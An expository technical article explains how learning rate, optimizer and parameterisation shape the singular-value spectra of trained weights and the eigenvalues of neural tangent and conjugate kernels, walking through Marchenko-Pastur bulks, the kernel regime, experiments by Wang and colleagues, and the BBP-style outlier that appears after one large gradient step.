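# How the learning rate and other hyperparameters change the spectra of trained weights and empirical kernels

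## Weight spectra, empirical kernels and the kernel regime

A neural network multiplies its input by matrices of adjustable numbers, the weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function between multiplications. Training starts from random matrices and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit the data. The learning rate sets the size of those steps. It is one of the hyperparameters, the settings a person picks before training. Others are the batch size, the strength of weight decay (which pulls the weights toward zero) and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

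The learning rate and other hyperparameters affect a trained network's spectra as well as its training speed. Two runs of the same network on the same data can both fit the training set but differ visibly in the singular values of their weight matrices and the eigenvalues of their kernel matrices. A kernel matrix measures how similarly the network treats each pair of training examples. In some runs the spectra barely change during training, and the network behaves like regression with a fixed kernel. Larger changes often occur because the network has adapted its internal representation to the task.

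### A two-layer network and its random starting point

A network with two layers is enough to show most of these effects. For an input x with d coordinates, its output is

f(x) = (1/√h) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x/√d), summed over i = 1, …, h.

The width h is the number of hidden units. The vectors wᵢ are the rows of an h × d weight matrix W, the numbers vᵢ are the output weights, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained this network in four ways with h = 1500, d = 1000 and n = 2000 training examples. The running example uses these sizes.

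Training reduces a loss, such as the squared loss L = (1/2n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² for labels y₁, …, yₙ. Gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the vector of all the weights and η is the learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient on all n examples, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch at each step.

The singular values of W measure how much the matrix stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Their squares are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. The empirical spectral density is the histogram of these d eigenvalues, each given weight 1/d.

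Before training, the entries of W are independent standard normal draws. Nobody can predict a single entry, but the histogram is almost the same for every draw. As h and d grow with the ratio q = d/h fixed, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/h settle into the Marchenko-Pastur law, whose density is

ρ(x) = √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πqx) between the edges λ± = (1 ± √q)²,

and zero outside them. (Entries of variance σ² multiply the edges by σ². If h is smaller than d, a further d − h eigenvalues are exactly zero.) For the 1500 by 1000 matrix, q = 2/3, so the eigenvalues of WᵀW/1500 lie between (1 − √(2/3))² ≈ 0.034 and (1 + √(2/3))² ≈ 3.30. The singular values of W itself then run from about 7.1 to 70.4. At finite size the edges are slightly blurred.

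The eigenvalues spread out purely by chance. On average WᵀW/h is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues all equal 1, and the spread is this wide only because W does not have many times more rows than columns. With 1.5 million hidden units instead of 1500, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.95 to 1.05. The interval also depends on the normalisation. Dividing by d instead of h, as Wang and colleagues do in some plots, raises the upper edge for the same matrix from 3.30 to 4.95.

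This random mass of eigenvalues is the bulk, and it is the baseline for judging a trained matrix. Wang and colleagues distinguish three shapes that a spectrum can have after training:

- an unchanged bulk, where the trained histogram lies on top of the initial one;
- a bulk with outliers, where one or a few isolated eigenvalues sit beyond the edge (random matrix theory names the threshold for their escape the BBP transition);
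- a heavy tail, where the upper part of the spectrum falls off roughly as a power law and has no sharp edge.

An unchanged bulk is only weak evidence that training left the matrix unchanged. One eigenvalue in a thousand carries a thousandth of the histogram's mass, so an outlier can appear while the bulk stays where it was. Eigenvectors can also rotate without changing any eigenvalue. The three shapes don't cover every case, either. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) reports a stable bulk with a few outliers in convolutional networks trained on small images, but a bulk that changed shape during training in GPT-style language models.

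### Two kernels computed from the network

An empirical kernel shows how a network treats its training examples, which a weight spectrum does not. It is an n × n matrix with an entry for every pair of the n examples. "Empirical" means that the matrix is computed from an actual finite network and not from an infinite-width formula. Two such kernels are common in the literature.

The conjugate kernel (CK) compares two inputs by the hidden activations they produce:

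K_CK(x, x′) = (1/h) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x/√d) φ(wᵢ·x′/√d).

If W stays fixed and only the output weights train, the network is a linear model on its hidden activations, and the fit depends on those activations only through the CK.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced, compares two inputs by the gradients of the output with respect to all the weights. In the two-layer network the derivative with respect to vᵢ is φ(wᵢ·x/√d)/√h, and the derivative with respect to wᵢ is vᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x/√d) x/√(hd). Taking inner products and adding them up gives

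K_NTK(x, x′) = (x·x′/d) · (1/h) Σᵢ vᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x/√d) φ′(wᵢ·x′/√d) + K_CK(x, x′).

The first term comes from training W and the second from training the output weights. When an entry is large, a weight change that raises the output on x also raises it on x′.

That property makes the NTK the matrix that governs training. Let J be the n × p matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the p weights, so that K = JJᵀ is the NTK. Take the loss ½‖f − y‖² and let the steps become infinitely small. The weights then move as dθ/dt = −Jᵀ(f − y). The outputs move as J times that, and since the labels are constant,

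d(f − y)/dt = −K(f − y).

If K stays constant, this equation separates into an independent equation for each eigenvector of K. The part of the residual f − y along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so the network learns directions with large eigenvalues first. For 512 handwritten digits and a network of width 10,000, Jacot and colleagues computed leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, normalised to equal the decay rates. At learning rate 1, the residual falls by a factor of e in about 22 steps along the first direction and in more than 900 along the second. The first direction is almost a constant function, so the network learns the average label quickly and the differences between digits much more slowly.

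How fast a network can fit its labels therefore depends on where the labels lie relative to the top eigenvectors. Kernel-target alignment (KTA) condenses this into one number:

KTA = yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖_F),

where the Frobenius norm ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. KTA equals 1 when K is a positive multiple of yyᵀ, a kernel whose only active direction is the label vector. For the identity matrix, which favours no direction, it is 1/√n, or about 0.022 for 2000 examples. Multiplying K by a constant leaves KTA as it was, so a rise in KTA reflects a change in the kernel's shape and not in its size.

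### When the kernel stays fixed

The exponential decay above assumed a constant K. In a real network K depends on the weights and moves with them. The assumption holds exactly for the linearised network,

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀),

which replaces the network by its first-order expansion around the initial weights θ₀. Its gradients never change, so neither does its NTK. Training is in the kernel regime, or lazy, when the real network stays close to this linear model until training stops. Fitted to the end under squared loss, the linear model predicts f₀(x) + K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)) on a new input x, where X is the training set and K the initial NTK. That is kernel regression, and it gives a benchmark: if a trained network beats it on test data, the fixed kernel cannot account for the result.

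Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the NTK converges to a matrix that stays constant throughout training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to discrete gradient descent. It showed that the gap between a finite-width network and its linear model shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width if η is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting NTK. In the paper's experiments, the linear model tracked even a wide residual network on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. The learning rates were chosen to be small enough for the continuous-time approximation to hold, so this agreement is evidence about small learning rates.

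*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) attributes lazy training to the scale of the model's output rather than to its width. If the output of almost any differentiable model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights need to travel only a distance of order 1/α to fit the labels, and the gradients hardly change over so short a path. A two-layer network of width h whose sum over hidden units is multiplied by a(h) becomes lazy as it widens whenever h·a(h) grows without limit, which is true of the usual prefactor 1/√h but not of 1/h. Chizat and colleagues also deliberately made standard convolutional networks lazy and found that they performed worse, which counts against laziness as the explanation of why such networks work.

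### The linear-width limit and two parameterisations

In the infinite-width theory, h grows while the dataset stays fixed, so the eigenvalues of WᵀW/h all collapse to 1 and there is no bulk to study. Most work on spectra instead uses the linear-width limit, in which the sample size n, the input dimension d and the width h grow together in fixed proportion (n/d = 2 and h/d = 1.5 in the running example). In this limit, the eigenvalues keep the full spread of the Marchenko-Pastur law, and a single outlier lies outside it. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, use the same setting under the name "proportional limit" and consider it closer to practice, where the width is seldom much larger than the dataset.

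In the NTK parameterisation, all weights start as standard normal draws, each layer's sum is divided by the square root of its number of terms, and the learning rate stays constant as width grows. The two-layer formula at the start of the section follows this rule. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, analysed one gradient step under this parameterisation. Each hidden activation changes by an amount of order 1/√h, because its gradient is multiplied by an output weight that is of order 1/√h after scaling. The output changes by an amount that does not shrink with width, because the h small changes, each multiplied by its own small output weight, have the same sign and add up. So in a very wide network the function changes while the activations, and therefore the CK, barely change.

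μP, short for maximal update parameterisation, is Yang and Hu's alternative. In the two-layer case it amounts to dividing the output sum by h instead of √h and multiplying the learning rate by h to compensate. Every activation then moves by an amount that does not shrink with width, and the CK changes even in the infinite-width limit. This is feature learning, a change of the internal representation that depends on the task.

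| Two-layer network, standard normal weights | NTK parameterisation | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the output sum | 1/√h | 1/h |
| Learning rate | η | ηh |
| Typical output before training | order 1 | order 1/√h |
| Change in one hidden activation after a step | order 1/√h | order 1 |
| Infinite-width limit | kernel regime | feature learning |

Yang and Hu proved that, within a broad family of such scaling rules, any rule under which training neither blows up nor stalls gives either feature learning or the kernel regime at infinite width, but never both. The theorem assumes that the number of training steps does not grow with width and that all layers share one learning-rate exponent. At finite width the distinction is less strict. A network in the NTK parameterisation can learn features, and one in μP can be made lazy. Lauditi and colleagues add a multiplier γ to the output scaling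 for this purpose and recover the kernel regime as γ → 0.

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, dispute how much of the difference is due to the parameterisation. Under the standard parameterisation, the default in most software, their analysis of SGD allows a learning rate of order 1/√h for hidden layers but only 1/h for the output layer. A single global rate must stay within the smaller limit, so the hidden layers' weights hardly change. With a separate rate for each layer, and under their own assumptions about how far weights and data become correlated, all the parameterisations they studied can learn features. The learning rate is therefore part of the parameterisation, and the label "NTK" or "μP" means little without it. The best rate can also change with width. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*,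 proved for linear networks that it tends to a nonzero constant under μP but shifts toward zero under the standard parameterisation.

### Why a learning rate means nothing on its own

Suppose the software stores a matrix w and the network uses W = s·w. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by s, and converting the update of w back into an update of W multiplies it by s again. A learning rate of η on w therefore changes W by the same amount as a learning rate of s²η on W. In the NTK parameterisation, s is one over the square root of the width. Jacot and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 1.0 and noted that it behaves much like 0.01 in a conventional network of width 100.

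The step size at a given learning rate also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged. Lee and colleagues sum the squared errors over the training set in their derivations, while Wang and colleagues average them. With 2000 examples, a learning rate of 5 on the averaged loss gives the same step as 0.0025 on the summed loss. Some papers also include a factor in the update rule. For example, Ba and colleagues multiply the gradient by η√h, where h is the width, so at width 1500 their η = 1 multiplies the gradient by about 39.

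The Adam optimizer divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so its updates are roughly the size of the learning rate whatever the gradient, as Everett and colleagues stress. No fixed factor therefore converts an Adam learning rate into one for SGD. With Adam, averaging the loss instead of summing it changes almost nothing, and storing w in place of W = sw rescales the step in W by s, not by s² as with SGD.

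For plain gradient descent, ηλ/n is unaffected by these changes of convention, so it measures the size of a step better than η alone. With the averaged loss and a nearly constant kernel, one step multiplies the residual along an NTK eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ/n. Rescaling all the weights by s multiplies λ by s² and divides the matching learning rate by s², which leaves ηλ/n unchanged. Once ηλ/n exceeds 2 for the largest eigenvalue, the residual in that direction grows instead of shrinking. This threshold is the fixed-kernel version of a limit on sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives.

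## One network trained four ways, and why small steps leave the bulk unchanged

Wang and colleagues trained a network four times from the same initial weights and on the same data, changing only the optimizer and the learning rate. The trained spectra matched the initial ones in two of the runs. In the other two, SGD with a large learning rate produced an outlier, and Adam produced a heavy tail.

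### The four runs

The 2000 training inputs are independent vectors with 1000 standard normal coordinates. A fixed function, the teacher, supplies the labels:

y = σ*(β·x) + (τ/d)‖x‖² + noise.

Here β is a unit vector, σ* is a shifted and rescaled softplus (a smooth ramp), τ is 0.2 and the noise has standard deviation 0.3. In 1000 dimensions ‖x‖²/d is always close to 1, so apart from the noise, the labels depend on x almost entirely through its component along β. A network that has learned this structure should therefore treat β differently from the other directions.

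The trained network has 1500 tanh units and uses the NTK parameterisation. Both layers train on the averaged squared loss.

| Training procedure | η | Test error | R² | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | 0.636 | unchanged bulk |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | 0.606 | unchanged bulk |
| SGD | 22 | 0.238 | 0.761 | bulk with one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | 0.788 | heavy tail |
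| Kernel regression with the initial NTK | none | 0.3185 | 0.681 | none |

R² is the share of the labels' variance that the predictions explain. Both runs with an unchanged bulk did worse than the fixed kernel, and the other two did better. Longer training does not explain the difference. Gradient descent ran for about 8000 passes through the data and SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 ran for about 4000, while SGD at 22 needed about 80 and Adam fewer than 25.

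The table covers one architecture, one random initialization and synthetic Gaussian inputs, so the exact numbers will probably differ for other networks.

Learning rates of 0.1 and 5 both give small steps here. In a companion run the largest NTK eigenvalue started near 14, so a full-batch step at η = 5 shrinks the residual along even the fastest direction by only 5 × 14/2000, or 3.5%. SGD divides by the batch size instead of 2000, and in the companion run Wang and colleagues used batches of 32 with η = 24. If we ignore interactions between examples, one such step changes the output on each example in the batch by ηK(x, x)/32 times its residual, where K is the NTK. For this network K(x, x) is about 2.2, so the factor is about 1.6 and the step overshoots the label. With the same batch size and η = 0.1, the factor would be 0.007. The loss in the companion run did rise before it fell.

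### A threshold in the learning rate

To find the learning rate at which the outlier appears, Wang and colleagues trained the same network on the same data with SGD at a range of rates, stopping each run once the training loss fell below 10⁻⁵. Their plots cover rates from about 4 to 12. At the lower rates, the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ/d stays at the edge of the initial bulk, near 5. Past a threshold, it separates from the bulk, reaching roughly 11 at the highest rate. The largest CK eigenvalue behaves the same way.

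The eigenvectors change along with the eigenvalues. Below the threshold, the leading right singular vector of W is barely aligned with β. Above it, the two align clearly, and the leading eigenvectors of the CK and the NTK align with the label vector y. The strongest alignments in the plots are around 0.8, where 1 is perfect, while two random directions in 1000 dimensions would typically score about 0.03. The transition resembles the BBP transition in shape, but this has been observed rather than proved for networks with both layers trained to convergence. The proof by Ba and colleagues covers only an early step on the first layer.

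The outlier can appear without mini-batch noise. In a second sweep with full-batch gradient descent, an outlier aligned with β appeared at the largest learning rate that still converged, but no rate gave a heavy tail. Every network in the sweep, including the one with the outlier, predicted worse than the fixed initial kernel, with R² between about 0.58 and 0.65 compared with the kernel's 0.681.

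### Separating Adam from its learning rate

The Adam run in the main table differs from the SGD runs in both optimizer and learning rate, so the table alone doesn't show which of them produces the heavy tail. Further runs in the appendix of Wang and colleagues help separate the two. These runs use a softplus network and a tanh teacher, the reverse of the main table. AdaGrad, like Adam, rescales each gradient by the size of earlier ones.

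| Optimizer and learning rate | Layers trained | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.001 | first only (3000 units) | unchanged bulk | 0.362 |
| Adam, 0.002 | both | bulk with one outlier | 0.240 |
| Adam, 0.09 for 4 epochs, then SGD, 0.0005 | both | heavy tail | 0.225 |
| AdaGrad, 0.5 | both | heavy tail | 0.236 |

Adam produced all three shapes, so using Adam does not by itself imply a heavy tail. The most useful comparison is between Adam at 0.002 and Adam at 0.09 followed by SGD. Both runs train both layers of a network of the same size, and the run with larger Adam steps has the heavier tail. Step size may not be the only cause, because the runs also differ in batch size (64 against 32) and one switches optimizer. The run with an unchanged bulk is even harder to compare because its network is wider and its output layer is frozen.

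Earlier work reviewed in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) also points to step size, because large full-batch steps of gradient descent or Adam create a spike and later a heavy tail in controlled teacher–student models, even without gradient noise.

The test errors in this second table give little reason to prefer a heavy tail to a single outlier. AdaGrad's heavy-tailed network had a test error of 0.236, and Adam's network with one outlier had 0.240. The gap between 0.238 and 0.211 in the main table may therefore be due more to other differences between the runs than to the tail.

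The runs differ, though, in where they hold information about the teacher. In the runs with one outlier, the leading singular vector of W aligns strongly with β. In the heavy-tailed runs, no single leading vector does, yet the CK of the main Adam run had a kernel-target alignment of about 0.3, the highest of the runs that Wang and colleagues compared, so the signal is probably spread across several eigenvectors.

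### Heavy tails with and without useful directions

A teacher with several hidden directions gives a better test of whether the tail holds anything useful. Wang and colleagues averaged five ReLU functions, each of a different direction, and trained a ReLU network with 2500 units on 5000 examples. The three spectral shapes appeared again:

- gradient descent at 15 left the bulk unchanged and had a test error of 0.339 (R² −0.71, worse than always predicting the average label);
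- SGD at 7.25 gave one outlier and an error of 0.108 (R² 0.45);
- Adam at 0.007 gave a heavy tail and an error of 0.087 (R² 0.56).

In the linear-width limit, regression with the initial kernel can learn only the linear part of a teacher. The networks trained here with SGD and Adam have errors smaller than the teacher's whole nonlinear part, so both learned some of that part.

To examine the tail, Wang and colleagues measured the principal angles between the span of the top 100 eigenvectors of WᵀW and the span of the five teacher directions. Adam's eigenvectors overlapped more with the teacher's directions than those from gradient descent or SGD. The effect is moderate for most of the directions. The plotted cosines for the second to fourth angles do not go much above 0.5, and 100 random directions out of 1000 would already give a cosine of about 0.32, because they capture a tenth of a typical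 vector's squared length. A further Adam run gives stronger evidence. It ended with five large outliers above a heavy-tailed bulk, the outliers' eigenvectors aligned strongly with the five teacher directions, and the test error was 0.017.

A heavy tail can also appear without any learning. When Wang and colleagues drew the initial weights from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, the CK had a heavy tail before training began. They also found a network whose weight spectrum was heavy-tailed after SGD training but whose test error was 1.475, with an R² of −0.48. These counterexamples show that a heavy tail is not enough for good generalisation, though heavier tails may still tend to go with better models among networks trained in ordinary ways.

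### A convolutional network and BERT

The ordering from the synthetic experiment partly holds on real images. Wang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and compared the NTK's spectrum before and after training.

| Optimizer | η | NTK spectrum after training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.008 | unchanged | 79% |
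| SGD, batch size 32, momentum 0.2 | 0.001 | heavier tail | 84% |
| Adam, batch size 32 | 0.001 | heavier still | 86.4% |

No new outlier appeared in any of these runs. This network's NTK has isolated large eigenvalues from the start, so on real data an outlier in the trained kernel is not evidence of learning without a comparison to the initial kernel. SGD and Adam used the same nominal learning rate here but took steps of different sizes, so comparing them still does not isolate the effect of the optimizer.

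For the fine-tuning experiment, Wang and colleagues started with BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, instead of a randomly initialized network. They fine-tuned it with SGD (η = 0.003, batch size 64, momentum 0.8) to classify tweets as positive or negative. The NTK required too much computation for a model of this size, so they tracked the CK. Test accuracy rose from 49.3% before fine-tuning to 81.9% after one epoch and 84.4% after twelve.

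The CK of the pretrained model already had a heavy tail and several outliers. During fine-tuning, its largest eigenvalue fell and then rose, and the bulk narrowed and then widened. Meanwhile, the leading eigenvector became more aligned with the new labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model unlearns some old features before it learns new ones. This fits the curves but is only one interpretation of a single run. The run does show that a model can learn without its top eigenvalue growing, because the alignment improved while that eigenvalue was falling.

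### Why the bulk does not move

Wang and colleagues prove only the invariance of the bulk, and they do so for a simpler procedure than the one in their experiments. Full-batch gradient descent trains only the first-layer matrix W, while the output weights v stay fixed, with no entry larger than 1 in absolute value. The inputs are Gaussian, the teacher is Lipschitz (its output changes at a bounded rate), and φ has bounded first and second derivatives. All sizes below refer to the linear-width limit.

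A single step is tiny. Let r = y − f(X) be the vector of residuals, and let X hold the inputs as columns. One step adds ηG to W, with

G = (1/(n√(dh))) [(v rᵀ) ⊙ φ′(WX/√d)] Xᵀ,

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The length of v is at most √h, the length of r is of order √n, and the largest singular value of X is of order √d. Multiplying these together, with φ′ bounded, gives a Frobenius norm for G of order

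√h · √n · √d / (n√(dh)) = 1/√n.

For n = 2000 that is about 0.02, up to a constant. The initial W has a Frobenius norm of about 1225 and a largest singular value of about 70.

Adding up a fixed number of such steps at a constant η gives Lemma 5.1, which bounds the Frobenius norm of the change in W/√d by C/n with high probability, where C depends on the number of steps. The changes in the CK and the NTK obey the same kind of bound. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value can move further than the largest singular value of the change, so every eigenvalue, including the largest, barely moves in this early phase.

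However, the network learns almost nothing over the steps the lemma covers, and its output on a new input changes by at most a constant times 1/√n. Fitting the labels takes a number of steps proportional to n/η, and the lemma gives no useful bound over that many steps.

Theorem 5.2 covers the whole of training. It allows η to be as large as a constant times n, but requires the ratio h/d to exceed some threshold γ*, for which the theorem gives no numerical value. Let α be a positive constant such that the initial NTK's smallest eigenvalue is at least 4α². (Such a constant exists because φ is nonlinear.) Then, with high probability and for every step t,

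‖r_t‖ ≤ (1 − ηα²/(2n))ᵗ ‖r₀‖ and ‖W_t − W₀‖_F ≤ 4‖r₀‖/α.

The training loss goes to zero, and the weights stay within a ball around their starting point. The proof has four steps:

1. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the entries of W. At the start its smallest singular value is at least 2α.
2. J varies slowly. Moving W by a distance D changes J by at most a constant times D/√h, because each hidden unit contributes only a small part of the output.
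3. The ball has radius 4‖r₀‖/α, which is of order √n. Inside it J changes by at most a constant times √(n/h). If the network is wide enough, this is less than α, so the smallest singular value of J stays above α throughout the ball.
4. As long as W is in the ball, the residual shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. The steps shrink with it, and their total length is at most the radius, so W never leaves.

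The bound on how far W travels does not depend on the learning rate η, for η up to the theorem's limit. Each step has a length of at most a constant times η‖r_t‖/n, and summing the shrinking residuals gives a factor of 2n/(ηα²), which cancels the η/n. With a larger rate, the steps are longer but fewer are needed.

Corollary 5.3 turns this distance into a statement about spectra. After division by √d, the total change in W has a Frobenius norm of at most some constant R, and so do the changes in the two kernels. For any two matrices of the same shape, the squared differences between their ordered singular values sum to at most the squared Frobenius norm of the difference. Applied to W_t/√d and W₀/√d, with singular values sᵢ(t) and sᵢ(0), this gives

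Σᵢ (sᵢ(t) − sᵢ(0))² ≤ R².

If m singular values each move by more than ε, then mε² ≤ R², so m is at most R²/ε². This bound does not grow with d. If R = 1 and ε = 0.1, for example, at most 100 singular values can move by more than 0.1, which is a tenth of them when d = 1000 but one in ten thousand when d is a million. As d goes to infinity, the fraction that can move by more than any fixed ε goes to zero, so the histogram of singular values does not change in the limit.

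The same inequality lets a few singular values move a long way. If a single one at the bulk edge, √4.95 ≈ 2.22, increased by the full R = 1, it would reach 3.22. Its square, the eigenvalue, would rise from 4.95 to 10.4, about as far as the outlier moved in the SGD sweep. So the theorem does not rule out the outliers seen at large learning rates, as Wang and colleagues state explicitly.

Their measurements suggest that training concentrates its changes in this way. When they increased n with the shape of the network fixed, both the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value of the scaled change in W stayed roughly constant. If a change with Frobenius norm 1 were spread evenly over 1000 directions, its largest singular value would be about 0.03, and would keep falling as the matrix grew. The stable largest singular value therefore suggests that the change has low rank, although the proof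 does not establish this.

For training other than gradient descent on the first layer, the evidence is experimental. Wang and colleagues found the same bounded changes when they trained the first layer with SGD at sizes up to n = 11,000, and when the network had fewer hidden units than training examples, so the width condition may be stricter than necessary. When they trained both layers, the output weights moved by an amount comparable to their initial size, and the Frobenius norm of the NTK's change no longer looked bounded. The argument that the NTK's bulk stays unchanged still works if this norm grows more slowly than √n. But the four runs in the main table trained both layers, so the corollary does not cover them.

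### An unchanged bulk can hide feature learning

A histogram of the NTK's eigenvalues is too coarse to show whether a network stayed in the kernel regime. Suppose training added 10 times the projection onto the label vector to the NTK of 2000 examples. Most of the 2000 eigenvalues would hardly move. But the typical eigenvalue of this NTK is only about 2, so the network would fit the labels several times faster, and its predictions would change as well.

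Each gradient step on a batch of B examples adds at most B rank-one terms to a weight matrix. For networks of any depth under μP, with the batch size and number of steps fixed as the width grows, Lauditi and colleagues derive a limiting spectrum with the original Marchenko-Pastur bulk plus a finite set of outliers. Their theory therefore predicts an unchanged bulk even though these networks learn features and have left the kernel regime.

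Wang and colleagues read the unchanged spectra of gradient descent at a learning rate of 5 and SGD at 0.1 as a sign that both runs stayed in the kernel regime. They have further evidence for gradient descent, whose leading eigenvectors show no alignment with the teacher or the labels. The test errors fit this reading less well, because a network that follows its linear model throughout training should match the fixed kernel's error of 0.3185, and these two runs had errors of 0.364 and 0.369. Either they drifted from the linear model in a way the histograms don't show, or the benchmark calculation differs from the training runs in some detail. It is fair to describe both runs as close to the kernel regime, but the spectra alone are not enough to support even this weaker claim.

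The title of the corollary's effect could also mislead in the other direction, since small steps are not what protects the bulk. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solve a linear model in which small steps erase it. A student matrix W learns to copy a teacher matrix W* of rank one from unlimited Gaussian data, and each step of gradient descent gives

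W ← (1 − η)W + ηW*.

Every step multiplies the random part of W by 1 − η. At η = 0.01, the bulk's eigenvalues fall to about 13% of their initial size after 100 steps. They eventually vanish for any η between 0 and 2, but more slowly when η is small.

The two results differ in how tightly the data constrain the weights. In the model of Park and colleagues, every output has its own label on an unlimited supply of inputs, so the data determine every entry of W and training must remove all the initial randomness. The network of Wang and colleagues has 1.5 million first-layer weights and only 2000 labels to fit, so the weights can fit the labels by moving a short distance, which leaves most of their initial randomness in place. Lauditi and colleagues connect the reshaped bulk of their language models to a similar cause, the large number of outputs. Training also reshapes the bulk in ImageNet classification,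 and a linear toy model whose number of outputs grows with its width reproduces the effect.

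## The isolated eigenvalue that appears after a large step

The theorem of Wang and colleagues allows an outlier at large learning rates but does not predict one. Ba and colleagues predict one for the first gradient step, when the weights are still random and the linear-width limit gives an exact answer. They find that one singular value leaves the bulk when the learning rate η reaches a threshold. Later results for larger steps and for a second step make the outlier weaker evidence of feature learning than it seems.

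### The first gradient is nearly a rank-one matrix

The network is again f(x) = (1/√h) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), but with a different scaling. The entries of W start with variance 1/d and the output weights vᵢ with variance 1/h, so the initial output is close to zero. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the labels come from a teacher f*, possibly with noise. The output weights stay fixed while W takes one full-batch step on the averaged squared loss, with step size η√h.

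Since the initial output is almost zero, the residuals are almost equal to the labels, and the step moves hidden unit i by

Δwᵢ ≈ η vᵢ · (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ φ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ.

The slope φ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) varies between hidden units and examples, around an average μ₁ = E[φ′(z)] for a standard normal z. If we put the average in its place, the whole update becomes

ΔW ≈ ημ₁ v β̂ᵀ, with β̂ = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ.

This matrix has rank one. Every hidden unit moves along the same direction β̂, by an amount proportional to its own output weight.

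The variation in the slopes contributes a remainder. Its Frobenius norm can be of the same order as the rank-one part's, but it is spread over so many directions that it is small in each. Ba and colleagues prove that the remainder's largest singular value is of order log²n/√n times the gradient's.

The vector β̂ is a crude linear regression estimate. Its average is E[x f*(x)] = μ₁*β, where the unit vector β is the direction of the teacher's linear part and μ₁* is the size of that part. Each of the d coordinates also has sampling noise with variance of about E[y²]/n, so the squared length of β̂ is close to μ₁*² + E[y²]·d/n.

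### The threshold

After the step, W is a random matrix plus a rank-one signal. Let ψ₁ = n/d and ψ₂ = h/d. The singular values of the random part end at 1 + √ψ₂, and two numbers describe the signal:

θ₁ = μ₁η √(μ₁*² + E[y²]/ψ₁) and θ₂ = μ₁μ₁*η.

The first is the strength of the whole signal and the second is the strength of its component along β. (The theorem as printed leaves label noise out of E[y²], but the proof includes it.) Theorem 3 of Ba and colleagues states that if θ₁ > ψ₂^(1/4), the largest singular value of W tends to

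s₁ = √((1 + θ₁²)(ψ₂ + θ₁²)/θ₁²),

and its singular vector u₁ on the input side satisfies

(u₁·β)² → (θ₂²/θ₁²) · (1 − (ψ₂ + θ₁²)/(θ₁²(θ₁² + 1))).

If θ₁ is below the threshold, s₁ stays at the bulk edge and the overlap tends to zero. In both cases the rest of the spectrum stays where it was.

The threshold comes from the equation for the outlier's position. Let λ₁, …, λ_h be the eigenvalues of the initial WWᵀ. In the limit, a number z above the bulk is an eigenvalue of the updated matrix if

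(1/h) Σᵢ λᵢ/(z − λᵢ) = 1/θ₁².

The left side is largest at the bulk edge, where it equals 1/√ψ₂, and falls steadily to zero as z moves away from the bulk. The maximum is finite because the density of eigenvalues vanishes at the edge. The equation therefore has a solution only if 1/θ₁² < 1/√ψ₂, or θ₁ > ψ₂^(1/4). A weaker signal produces no eigenvalue outside the bulk. This is the BBP transition, with the learning rate controlling the signal strength.

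For example, a tanh network might learn from a noiseless ReLU teacher, with four training examples and two hidden units per input dimension (ψ₁ = 4, ψ₂ = 2). Then μ₁ ≈ 0.606, μ₁* = 0.5 and E[y²] = 0.5, so θ₁ ≈ 0.371η. The threshold θ₁ = 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19 is reached at η ≈ 3.2, and the bulk ends at 2.41.

| η | θ₁ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.41 (bulk edge) | 0 |
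| 3.5 | 1.30 | 2.42 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 2.65 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 3.71 | 4.11 | 0.61 |

Just above the threshold, the singular vector already contains some information about the teacher, but the singular value is less than 0.01 beyond the edge, so it would be hard to see in a histogram of a finite matrix's singular values.

As η grows, the overlap approaches an upper limit of θ₂²/θ₁², which is 2/3 here, because a larger step amplifies the noise in β̂ together with the signal. Only more data per dimension raises this limit.

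An outlier can appear even when the step does not align the weights with the teacher direction β, because the threshold depends on θ₁, which includes the noise, and not on θ₂. If the teacher is |β·x|, an even function with no linear part, then μ₁* = 0 and E[y²] = 1, so θ₁ ≈ 0.303η. An outlier then appears once η exceeds about 3.9, but its overlap with β is zero.

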